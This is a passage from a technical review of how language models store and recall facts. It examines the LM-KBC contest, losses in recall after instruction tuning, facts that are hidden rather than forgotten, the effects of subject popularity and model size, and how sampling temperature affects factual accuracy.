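where S is the set of predicted objects, G the set of correct ones and T the number of matches. Someone who lists Haiti and Cuba as the Dominican Republic's land neighbours gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, since only Haiti is right. Some questions have no correct object, such as the one about the land borders of Mauritius. For these, an empty answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Nearly a fifth of the questions are of this kind, so the contest also tests whether a system can tell when to leave the answer blank.

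Khalil and Mourad came third, with an average of 0.684. They showed the base version of Gemma 3 27B a few solved examples, sampled 64 to 256 continuations for each question and kept the answers that recurred often enough. Their best system for the tuned version, which used its chat interface, scored 0.568, even though they gave the model a definition of the relation, six examples and a different hint for each sample. The model then checked every candidate answer with a yes-or-no question.

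The two systems differ in much more than the model's parameters, so the gap of 0.116 doesn't measure the effect of tuning. It is fairer to run the completion system on both the tuned and untuned versions of each model. In that comparison, the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.085 lower, about three-quarters of the original gap. The drop was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and Gemma 2 27B showed no drop.

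Tuned models can achieve moderate scores on this task. Another entry, *REAP* (2026), scored 0.62 with a tuned version of Mistral Small 24B. Khalil and Mourad tested a later release of that model and got 0.613 with chat prompts and 0.615 with completion prompts. They had no base version of it for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores how much tuning lowered its performance.

### Four pairs of models

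Khalil and Mourad used the preliminary area test to choose a model. It took about an hour of computing on one graphics processor per model version, and it asked for each area in several wordings, such as "X covers an area of". The "voted" score is the accuracy of majority vote, and the "ceiling" is the share of places for which the right answer appeared at least once in the 8 to 12 samples. All figures are percentages:

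| Model | Base voted, completion | Tuned voted, chat | Tuned voted, completion | Base ceiling | Tuned ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

The third column of scores is a control for the chat template. When given the same kind of unfinished sentence as the base model, the tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better than in chat, and the tuned Gemma 3 12B did slightly worse. The template therefore can't be the main cause of the loss.

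The loss also depends on the model. Gemma 2 27B is as large as Gemma 3 27B but lost only 8 points, which could be chance on 100 questions. Khalil and Mourad infer that the loss comes from particular tuning runs, not from instruction tuning in general. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports similar variation in a test where a fact in the prompt conflicts with one the model has memorised. Later training changed how much models relied on each, and the change differed between model families.

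Two features of the area test make its figures less exact than they look. Khalil and Mourad report each version's score on its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 places they scored. If five wordings worked equally well, choosing the one that happened to score highest would add about five points at most, too few to explain the 29-point gap. The choice of relation matters more, because areas showed the largest loss of any relation in the full systems, and the loss over the whole contest was much smaller.

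### Forgotten or only improbable?

The fall in the ceiling is the main evidence for forgetting. Khalil and Mourad reason that if the ceiling holds, as in Gemma 2 27B, the model can still produce the right answers but is bad at selecting them, whereas if the ceiling collapses, the model can no longer produce them.

But 12 samples are too few to show that an answer has disappeared. If the tuned model gives the right area a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 12 samples is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it would take about 300 samples. Tuned models also tend to put most of their probability on a few continuations, which makes their samples more alike and lowers the ceiling even if the model has lost no facts. In their conclusions, Khalil and Mourad describe the base model's facts as "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output, which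 is more cautious than saying that it forgot them.

The base model's ceiling may be too high because it can include lucky guesses. A figure counts as right if it is within 5 per cent of the true area. Suppose a model has learned only that a lake's area is between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres, and guesses evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. Each guess has about a 4 per cent chance of being close enough, and 12 independent guesses have a 41 per cent chance of including a correct one. A model that guesses more widely can therefore have a higher ceiling without having learned more. The paper also attributes the tuned ceilings to the chat prompt in its table caption but to the completion prompt in its text.

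The voted scores are better evidence, because neither sharper probabilities nor a few lucky samples would make them fall from 88 to 58. For at least 30 of the places, the base model's most frequent answer was right and the tuned model's was wrong. The scores don't show whether the right figure has dropped to second place or become no more likely than any other number.

Both versions can be downloaded, so researchers could check this without sampling. They could compute the probability that the tuned model assigns to 68,800, the area of Lake Victoria in square kilometres, after "The total area of Lake Victoria is", then repeat the calculation with the names of other lakes. If the figure is clearly more probable after "Lake Victoria", the model still links the two, even if its answers rarely include the figure.

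### Tests where tuning helps

Tuned models do better in other comparisons. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents a test of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items. One asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. A program pairs the items in a model's list with those in the correct list, another model judges each pair, and the score is again an F1.

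The tuned version scored higher than the base version in all three pairs of models. On simple lists, Gemma 4 31B scored 12.6 per cent as a base model and 22.0 per cent when tuned. Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 7.2 to 12.0 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 35B from 12.0 to 18.5 per cent. Only the base models were given worked examples, so the comparison changes the prompt as well as the parameters. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that this is fair, because a base model without examples may fail to recognise what kind of answer is required. If the examples did help, they raised the base models' scores, which were still lower than the tuned models'.

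Better formatting may account for some of the gain, but probably not all. The base and tuned versions of Qwen 3.5 35B produced the right kind of list about equally often, at 52.0 and 51.7 per cent, while the overall F1 rose from 8.6 to 13.4. More likely, the gain arises because these questions combine recall with several conditions, and tuned models are better at applying conditions. Each contest question involves only one plain relation, so that skill has less effect there. The models also differ, and the newer ones may have had gentler tuning.

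As with changes of wording, an overall score can hide changes to individual facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore followed each multiple-choice question separately. They counted those a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and subtracted the share they would expect from guessing. With k options, and with accuracies a before and b after,

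forgetting = share of questions that go from right to wrong − (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

With four options and accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points. They counted gains the same way.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved substantially. This fits both sets of results above, because a tuned model can improve on average and still lose the kind of facts the contest tests. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had already used their lists of subject and object pairs to report differences between base models and their fine-tuned versions.

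Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model's answer to a question it gets right half the time can change from right to wrong without any training. Running an unchanged model twice would show how many such changes to expect. They also caution that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit a fact the model still has.

### What tuning teaches

Many researchers think that tuning adds little knowledge and mainly changes how a model uses what it has. Zhou and colleagues argued this in *LIMA* (2023). Calderon and colleagues cite that paper and *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that later training can teach models to use their knowledge better. They also cite the 2024 paper as evidence that new facts introduced during tuning may interfere with the use of old ones. Tuning could therefore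 lower recall even if it mainly changes how a model uses its knowledge.

The best evidence for the benefit comes from an experiment that separates learning facts from learning to answer questions. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, on invented countries and capitals. One copy saw 1,000 facts in five forms, including statements, questions and commands, while the other saw the same facts only as statements. Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts, all written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y".

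When the prompt began like the training sentence, both copies recalled more than 99 per cent of the new facts tested. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained on five forms recalled 97.7 per cent and the other recalled none. Since both had learned the new facts from identical text, the difference must come from their earlier training.

The practice helped even when its facts were false. In another run, Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with some other country's capital, in a form like "Capital of A: B". Recall of the new, correctly taught facts then averaged 68 per cent over two unfamiliar forms, compared with 1 per cent after statements alone. False answers can't have taught the model the right ones, so the practice must have taught it how to respond to such prompts.

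They also restored recall without further training. In the copy that had failed, they replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the state from a prompt that worked, and recall rose from 0 to 96 per cent. It reached 95 per cent even when the new state came from a prompt about a different country, so the replacement was not simply supplying the answer.

So a model can score zero on a fact it has fully learned, which makes a low ceiling weaker evidence of forgetting. But this doesn't explain the Gemma 3 result, because these facts stayed available in their original form, while the tuned Gemma 3 did badly in both chat and completion. The cause of that result would have to affect every way of asking.

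### Facts that come back

Training on new facts can have such a general effect. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people until it answered nearly all of them correctly. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 per cent, and it later rose only to about 20 per cent.

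To find out whether the old facts were gone, they trained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to 96 per cent. An invented birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept those facts throughout. The recovery is more convincing because this test required the complete answer, while the low scores counted only the first token.

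Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to so many facts at once. Prompts about the same attribute, such as "The hometown of [name] is", produce similar internal states for every person. Training the model on one new hometown therefore also shifts the states for all the people it was trained on earlier. If the new people come from a different set of cities, every update pushes the states towards those cities, and eventually the new cities outscore the old ones for everybody. The ranking of the old cities for each person hardly changes, so the model still has the information about who came from where.

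They tested this by splitting the change in the logits for each old fact a into two parts:

change = c + vₐ

Here c is the average change over all old facts about the attribute, and vₐ is the part specific to fact a. In a model trained on invented biographies, subtracting c removed the collapse entirely. The slow decline that remained came from vₐ. On this account, c makes facts harder to reach and vₐ gradually erases them, so both kinds of loss can occur in the same training run.

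Palit and colleagues ran a similar test on OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They trained it on new facts until it could no longer recall many old ones, then removed the strongest single direction from the total change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Recall also partly recovered on its own as training continued if the new facts were about invented people, but not if they were about real products and their manufacturers. Removing the direction still restored most of the old facts in the products case.

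These experiments make hidden facts a serious explanation for the instruction tax, but none of them used instruction tuning. A developer's tuning data are far more varied than a list of hometowns, and their effect may not be concentrated in one direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning did not change where they store factual knowledge. This is consistent with the facts surviving, but tuning could also overwrite individual facts in the same place. There is also no dependable general repair yet. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models, which combines the parameters of several versions into one, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

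### An experiment on Gemma 3

Removing part of a tuned model's update would be a quick test on Gemma 3, but the result could be ambiguous. Removing the whole update would turn the tuned model back into the base model, which knows the areas, so removing part of it might put back facts that tuning had erased. One direction per matrix probably can't hold thousands of separate facts, though the objection gets stronger with each further direction removed. The retraining test by Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem because it never uses the old parameters. For Gemma 3 27B it could run as follows:

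1. Collect places whose areas the base model states reliably and the tuned model does not, with the same completion prompt for both.
2. Train the tuned model briefly on a random half of these places.
3. Test it on the other half.
4. Repeat the test on places whose areas the base model never knew.

The last step measures how much the training improves guessing. Seeing a few hundred areas gives a model a better estimate of a typical lake's size, so more of its guesses will fall within the 5 per cent tolerance. If recall rises in step 3 and stays low in step 4, the tuned model still held the facts, and Khalil and Mourad's account of forgetting is wrong for those places.

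If the facts did not recover, the result would be harder to interpret, because a short course of training might not restore access to every fact the model still holds. Researchers could then train the tuned model on the lost areas and compare how many steps it needs to learn those with how many it needs for areas the base model never knew. If it learns the lost areas faster, it kept some trace of them. If both take equally long, erasure becomes the better explanation.

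## Which facts are recalled, and what a larger model changes

In the full systems that Khalil and Mourad compared, the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.203 lower than the base version on areas but only 0.012 lower on land borders. Scores differed even more between relations within a single system. The base model scored 0.958 on land borders and 0.316 on the seating capacity of venues. Recall therefore depends on the relation, and it also depends on how well known the subject is and how large the model is. Each of these could affect what a model stores, how easily it retrieves it, or both.

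### Popular and rare subjects

Models do worse on obscure subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) examined this with PopQA, a set of questions that defines a fact's rarity by the popularity of its subject. Researchers usually attributed the weakness to limited capacity, meaning that models had not stored the rare facts.

WikiProfile can test that explanation because it measures encoding and recall separately. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking, and its last row multiplies the two rows above it:

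| | Most-viewed pages, % | Least-viewed pages, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| All facts that are encoded and recalled | 84.2 | 59.8 | 24.4 |

If Gemini had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones and still recalled 63.3 per cent of them, the 59.8 in the last row would rise only to 63.0. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from facts that the model encodes but doesn't recall. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap for 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest, Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, for which facts they don't encode remain a large part of the shortfall.

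The two gaps are hard to compare, though, because encoding is so close to 100 per cent that there is little room for a difference. Gemini failed to encode 0.5 per cent of the popular facts and 5.5 per cent of the rare ones, eleven times the rate. It failed to recall 15.4 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded and 36.7 per cent of the rare ones, only 2.4 times the rate. So rarity strongly affects storage too, even though a model this good rarely fails to store a fact. Some of the recall gap may also be spurious, because any rare facts that Gemini guessed from the source passage would count as encoded but not recalled.

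Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect proxy for what a model saw in training and expect a more direct measure to show stronger effects. Page views measure visits to a whole page, so even an obscure detail on a celebrity's page counts as popular.

Pan and colleagues used a closer measure. For each ElephantBench question, they counted the documents in a public web corpus that support each of the competing accounts, such as 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birth. They then used a regression to relate both counts to the models' answers. The table shows the change in each outcome, in percentage points, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each count. The figures of −4.0 and +0.3 follow from the others, because the three outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

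| More documents for | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more documents give the common account, models fail completely less often, but the extra answers usually give only that account. Models tend to state both accounts when many documents also give the less common one. A subject's fame is therefore not enough for a model to state both. Mother Teresa is famous, but whether a model recalls 27 August seems to depend on how many documents give that date.

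These are associations, and the corpus is not any model's training data, which developers seldom disclose. It consists of documents that a quality filter had rejected, so counts from it may not reflect how often a claim appears in better sources. The differences between fields still fit the same explanation. Averaged over the models, complete recall was 38.7 per cent for people, organisations and events, 12.0 per cent for government and civic affairs, and 6.2 per cent for consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia, which developers often repeat in training data, gives prominent people and events more exposure than product prices or vote counts.

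### Different names for the same subject

A well-known subject may also have little-known names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RedirectQA, which tests recall of the same fact using several names for its subject, including aliases, abbreviations and misspellings. Models' answers were fairly consistent when the spelling, accents or punctuation changed, but less consistent when the question used an alias or an abbreviation. A question about Prince, for example, might use the name Prince Rogers Nelson.

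Accuracy was associated with how often the particular name occurs in text, and in many cases also with how often the subject occurs under all its names combined. The second association suggests that a model can use at least some of what it learns under one name to answer questions that use another. If it memorised a separate set of facts for each name, texts about Prince would not help it answer questions about Prince Rogers Nelson. So when a model answers correctly under the common name but fails under the rare one, it may well have learned the fact but be unable to recall it from the rare name.

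This seems to conflict with ElephantBench, where replacing a name with a description made almost no difference on average. But an unfamiliar alias may give a model much less information than those descriptions did.

### Six relations and four reasons for low scores

The LM-KBC contest shows how much recall varies between relations. *REAP*, another entry, used a different model and a different method from Khalil and Mourad's, but its scores follow nearly the same order:

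| Relation | Test questions | Khalil and Mourad | *REAP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders of a country | 67 | 0.958 | 0.95 |
| Stock exchanges of a company | 100 | 0.872 | 0.73 |
| Area of a place | 100 | 0.820 | 0.77 |
| City of death | 100 | 0.570 | 0.53 |
| Winners of an award | 10 | 0.338 | 0.37 |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 98 | 0.316 | 0.23 |

The order therefore holds for more than one model, but it doesn't rank the relations by how well models have learned them, because the low scores have different causes.

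Seating capacity is the clearest case of poor recall. Areas and capacities are both single numbers scored with a 5 per cent tolerance, so the scoring rule alone can't explain why areas score 0.820 and capacities 0.316. *REAP* often confused venues with larger ones of the same name in the same city. Capacities also change when a stadium is rebuilt, so training documents may give several figures for one venue, whereas the area of a lake is fairly stable. Khalil and Mourad doubled the samples for both numerical relations from 64 to 128 without any benefit, so chance in sampling is probably not why the right capacity loses the vote. Either the model hasn't stored it or other numbers are consistently more probable.

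The score of 0.570 for city of death depends heavily on questions that have no answer. About 40 per cent of the people in these questions are alive, so a system that always left the answer blank would score about 0.40, which makes 0.570 much less impressive. Khalil and Mourad also report a precision of 0.900 and a recall of 0.630 for this relation. These figures make sense if a blank prediction counts as fully precise and a blank reference as fully recalled. On that reading, the system wrongly named a city for about 10 of the 100 people, left the answer blank for about 33 whose city of death is known, and named the right city for only about 23 of the roughly 60 people who had died.

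Many of those blanks arose because the system named a city only if at least 40 per cent of its 128 samples agreed on it. This threshold was chosen to give the best score on the training questions. Some of the missing cities may have been the model's most frequent answer but fallen below the threshold. A lower threshold would recover those cities but also produce more invented places of death for living people. The 0.570 therefore reflects both how much the model recalls and how well the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

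Award winners also have a low score because the lists are long. The Nobel Prize in Physics has 229 recipients in the contest's training data. A system that named 50 of them without a mistake would get an F1 of 2 × 50 / (50 + 229), or 0.36. A score of 0.338 for awards can therefore mean dozens of correct names per award, whereas 0.316 for seating capacity means that the system got no credit on about two-thirds of the questions. The test also has only 10 awards, so a single one can move the average by up to 0.1.

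Long lists depend strongly on how a system asks for them. *REAP* made six requests for each award: a general one, four for different periods, and one for less prominent or non-Western recipients. This scored 0.25 on the validation questions, while a single request scored 0.00. A score of exactly zero suggests that something besides recall went wrong, such as unreadable output. But both approaches used the same model, so it could state many winners that the single request did not elicit.

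More requests also bring in more false names. Khalil and Mourad note that a real winner who turns up in 3 of 64 samples is hard to tell from an invented one by frequency alone. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about each rare candidate. On the validation data, a real winner scored higher than a false one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding back the names that passed this check raised the score for awards by only 0.027.

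### Lists and their details

The contest can't show whether length itself makes a list hard, because its longest lists all belong to one relation. ListQA is more useful for this question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that every model they compared on it scored higher on lists of exactly three items than on longer ones, but typically by only 1 to 3 points. Scores changed little between four and eight items.

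F1 hardly changes with the length of the list, partly because it gives credit for each item. Suppose a model has an independent 60 per cent chance of recalling each item, whatever the list's length. On average it will recall 60 per cent of the items on a list of three or of eight, but its chance of recalling the whole list falls from 22 per cent for three items to less than 2 per cent for eight. Someone who needs every item is much worse off with the longer list.

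Asking for details about each item matters far more. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the models tested without thinking, 36.5 per cent. With thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 per cent on simple lists and 24.9 per cent on lists with details, such as the recipient and result of each award nomination. An item on a detailed list counts only if its details are also right. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each of three details right, it would get all three right only 51 per cent of the time.

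Models could also fail because they can't assemble facts they have into the requested list. To test this, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave some models the Wikipedia page from which the question came:

| Model | Score from memory, % | Score with the page, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |

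Assembling the list is not the main difficulty for the stronger models. When given the page, Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well on lists with details (82.8 per cent) as on simple ones (86.0). Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the bottleneck is retrieving facts from the parameters, but the page would help just as much if the model had never stored the facts. Telling the two explanations apart would require running an encoding test like WikiProfile's on the same tables.

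As in ElephantBench, some patterns in the scores suggest that training coverage affects recall. Every model did better on questions about fixed historical facts than on questions limited to a range of years, and models did worst on African and Asian subjects. A range of years also adds a condition that the model has to apply, so the first comparison does not test coverage alone. The second uses relatively few questions, because 78 per cent of the set concerns North America.

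### Storage and access in larger models

Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, so models from one family can be compared. According to Calderon and colleagues, the share of WikiProfile facts that the models fail to encode falls from 85 per cent with 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share they encode but can't recall even with thinking rises from 13 to 32 per cent, with a peak of 33 at 12 billion. The researchers conclude that size increases what these models store but does not necessarily improve what they can access.

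That conclusion depends on counting recall failures as a share of all facts. If a model encodes a share E of the facts and recalls a share r of those, then

recall failures = E × (1 − r)

A model that encodes 14 per cent of the facts can't fail to recall more than 14 per cent, however bad its recall is. As E grows, more failures become possible. The table separates the two quantities for answers without thinking, with r calculated from the published shares:

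| Parameters | Facts encoded (E), % | Encoded facts recalled (r), % | Recall failures, % of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 24 | 32.5 |
| 12 billion | 63.8 | 37 | 40.2 |
| 27 billion | 76.4 | 47 | 40.2 |

Recall failures made up 40 per cent of all facts for the largest model. They would have made up 72 per cent if it had recalled only 6 per cent of what it encoded, like the smallest model. So the largest model both encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also did better on both measures than their mini versions, although OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes and they may differ in other ways. GPT-4.1 encoded 96 per cent of the facts and recalled 69 per cent of those, compared with 84 and 49 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent and recalled 65 per cent of those, compared with 83 and 53 per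 cent for GPT-5 mini.

The rise in r may understate the improvement. The facts that only a larger model encodes are probably rarer on average, and rare facts are harder to recall, so they should lower r. One could remove this effect by comparing recall only on the facts that all four Gemma models encode, which number at most about 300 of the 2,150.

Storage and access may also not be separate abilities. A model might hold each fact more or less strongly, and need to hold it more strongly to answer all four questions than to complete the original passage. Larger models would then do better on both tests because they hold facts more strongly, and any model would do better on popular facts for the same reason. The errors on reverse questions fit this idea. Smaller models fail in both directions on most of the facts they don't know. In larger models, the most common pattern is failure on reverse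 questions only, which accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the facts they don't know. Recall seems to become reliable first in the direction of the source text.

Results on ElephantBench for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family show a similar pattern over a wider range of sizes. The last column gives complete recall as a share of the questions on which the model had complete or partial recall:

| Parameters | Complete recall, % | Partial recall, % | Failed recall, % | Complete share, % |
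|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 | 9 |
| 9 billion | 12.25 | 46.25 | 41.50 | 21 |
| 27 billion | 19.47 | 55.48 | 25.05 | 26 |
| 122 billion | 28.24 | 57.22 | 14.53 | 33 |
| 397 billion | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 | 35 |

Partial recall more than triples because larger models can give one account for many more questions. The share of complete recall also rises, about fourfold, so the increase in partial recall does not indicate worse access to the other account.

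Models of the same size can also differ in how completely they recall. The newer Qwen 3.6 27B had complete recall on only 10.2 per cent of the questions, about half the figure for Qwen 3.5 27B, but it failed on 28.1 per cent, hardly more than the older model's 25.1. It could still give an account for most questions but was less likely to give both. Its later training may have made it more likely to give only one answer. If so, it may have learned more of the second accounts than its score suggests.

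The way a question is asked can also hide a larger model's advantage. When *REAP* simply asked for the answers to LM-KBC's validation questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.42 and Mistral Small 24B scored 0.43. With prompts written for each relation and step-by-step reasoning, they scored 0.51 and 0.65. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause of the 0.14 gap.

Size itself can mean two things, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. These are called mixture-of-experts models. Khalil and Mourad found that one with 30 billion parameters did worse on areas than ordinary models with 24 billion, and they suggest that the amount of computation per token is what counts. Their models came from different developers, however. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the evidence points the other way:

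| Model | Parameters used per token | ElephantBench, complete recall, % | ListQA without thinking, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 3 billion | 21.0 | 13.4 |

The 35B model does about as well as the 27B model while using a ninth as many parameters per token, and clearly better than the 9B model while using a third as many. For recalling facts, the total number of parameters seems to matter more than the number used per token. One would expect this if much of the benefit of size comes from having more room to store facts.

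## Does a higher temperature uncover facts or add errors?

Suppose we ask a model where Oasis played their first gig. It gives the Haçienda a probability of 0.5, the Boardwalk 0.3 and Band on the Wall 0.2. The Boardwalk is correct, but greedy decoding always produces the Haçienda. Random sampling sometimes produces the Boardwalk, so it can recover a fact that greedy decoding misses. But when the correct answer is the most probable one, sampling can replace it with a wrong one.

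### One question at three temperatures

If each venue is a single token, the temperature formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Haçienda | Boardwalk (correct) | Band on the Wall | Boardwalk at least once in ten samples, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 93 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 98 |

Most of the benefit comes from sampling at all, rather than from raising the temperature. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 adds only two percentage points to the Boardwalk's chance on each draw. No temperature can raise that chance above one third, because the three venues become equally likely at very high temperatures.

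Someone who wants to know the venue still has to choose among the ten answers, some of which may be guesses. A majority vote usually chooses the Haçienda. At T = 1, the Boardwalk wins the vote about 21 per cent of the time with ten samples, if ties are broken at random, and about 1 per cent of the time with 100. More samples make the vote less likely to be right on this question, because the most probable answer wins more reliably.

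A real model also gives a little probability to many other wrong answers. Suppose the last 0.2 is spread evenly over 200 venues instead of going to Band on the Wall. The Boardwalk's probability is then 0.26 at T = 0.5, rises to a maximum of 0.33 at about T = 0.8, and falls to 0.30 at T = 1 and 0.07 at T = 2, where the 200 unlikely venues together have 83 per cent of the probability. When there are many unlikely wrong answers, a moderate temperature can therefore help, but a high one does harm.

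Raising the temperature reduces accuracy more for longer answers, because the program draws every token at the same temperature. Suppose each token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.1. At T = 2, the probability of a correct one-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and the probability of a correct five-token answer falls from 0.59 to 0.24.

Temperature can change the ranking of complete answers even though it doesn't change the ranking of tokens at each step. In the earlier example, greedy decoding starts with "New" (0.40) and misses "Paris" (0.35), although "Paris" is the more probable complete answer at T = 1. Below a temperature of about 0.2, "New York" becomes more probable than "Paris", because the probability of "New" rises relative to "Paris" while "York" and "Delhi" remain equally likely. If Paris is the correct answer, a vote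 over samples at T = 1 can find it when greedy decoding doesn't.

### Correct answers that break

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how far they could raise the temperature before correct answers became wrong. They tested five models on closed-book versions of the question sets SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For each model and set, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0. The prompt contained two worked examples, and an answer could have at most five tokens. They then asked every question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2.

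Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and question set. It fell more for the two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, than for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B. The Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases.

Fastowski and colleagues call the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct the breaking temperature, t_b. Their Factual Robustness Score combines it with the entropy H, which measures how widely the model spread its probability when it first gave the answer. For each token of that answer they take the ten most probable candidates and compute

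H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

and then average over the tokens. H is 0 if one candidate has all the probability and 1 if all ten are equally likely. The score is

f = (1 − H)ᵈ × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

where a larger exponent d makes uncertainty count more heavily. With d = 1, an answer that has an entropy of 0.2 and breaks at T = 1 gets f = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2/2 = 1.5, and so a score of 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. An answer that has not broken by T = 2 gets a score of 1.

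These scores are hard to read because the scale is so compressed. An answer with zero entropy scores 0.69 if it breaks at T = 0.2, the lowest temperature tested, and 0.80 if it breaks at T = 2, the highest. Since no answer that breaks can score above 0.80, an average above that level shows that some answers never broke. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of unbroken answers that would produce each average:

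| Model | Average score, d = 1 | Average score, d = 50 | Answers that never broke, at least, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 | 0.587 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 | 0.663 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.855 | 0.740 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.935 | 0.878 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.923 | 0.875 | 61 |

Qwen 2.5 14B still gave at least two-thirds of its correct answers at least half the time at every temperature up to 2. Something besides model size also affects the score, since the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored higher than the Llama model with 8 billion.

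The breaking temperature depends on how the model spreads probability across wrong answers, as well as on its confidence in the right one. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9. If one wrong token has the other 0.1, the correct token's probability stays above one half at every temperature. If 1,000 wrong tokens share the 0.1 equally, the correct token's probability drops below one half at about T = 1.3. Sampling at T = 1 would produce the correct token equally often in both cases.

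This may partly explain why entropy predicted the breaking temperature only loosely. The correlation averaged −0.48 for most of the models and was −0.24 for GPT-4o mini. In the example, the answer with 1,000 rivals breaks first but has the lower entropy, because H covers only the ten most probable tokens and misses nearly all of the tail.

Answer length probably affects the score too. Fastowski and colleagues took each model's 1,000 most robust and 1,000 least robust answers and sorted them by type of question. Depending on the model, up to 73 per cent of the numerical questions in this selection were among the most robust, while questions about the names of people and groups did worst. The researchers suggest that a number such as a year takes fewer tokens than a name, which leaves fewer chances for error. If so, a low score for a name doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds that fact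 less firmly than a date.

The five-token limit may add some losses unrelated to facts, because at a high temperature a model is more likely to start with a phrase such as "The answer to this question" and run out of tokens before it names anyone. On the other hand, the marking became more lenient after the first round, in which an answer had to match the reference exactly to enter the test. Later answers only had to contain it.

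Fastowski and colleagues conclude that a fact is not robustly stored if a correct answer turns wrong as the temperature rises towards 1. This fits the view that knowing a fact means stating it reliably. Their conclusion matters most for answers that turn wrong at or below T = 1, since those are wrong more than half the time when the model samples from its own unmodified probabilities. An answer that turns wrong only at T = 1.8 is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform in ordinary use. Someone who thinks that models hold facts they fail to state would say that the correct answer at T = 0 already showed that the model had the fact, and that the later errors come from the sampling.

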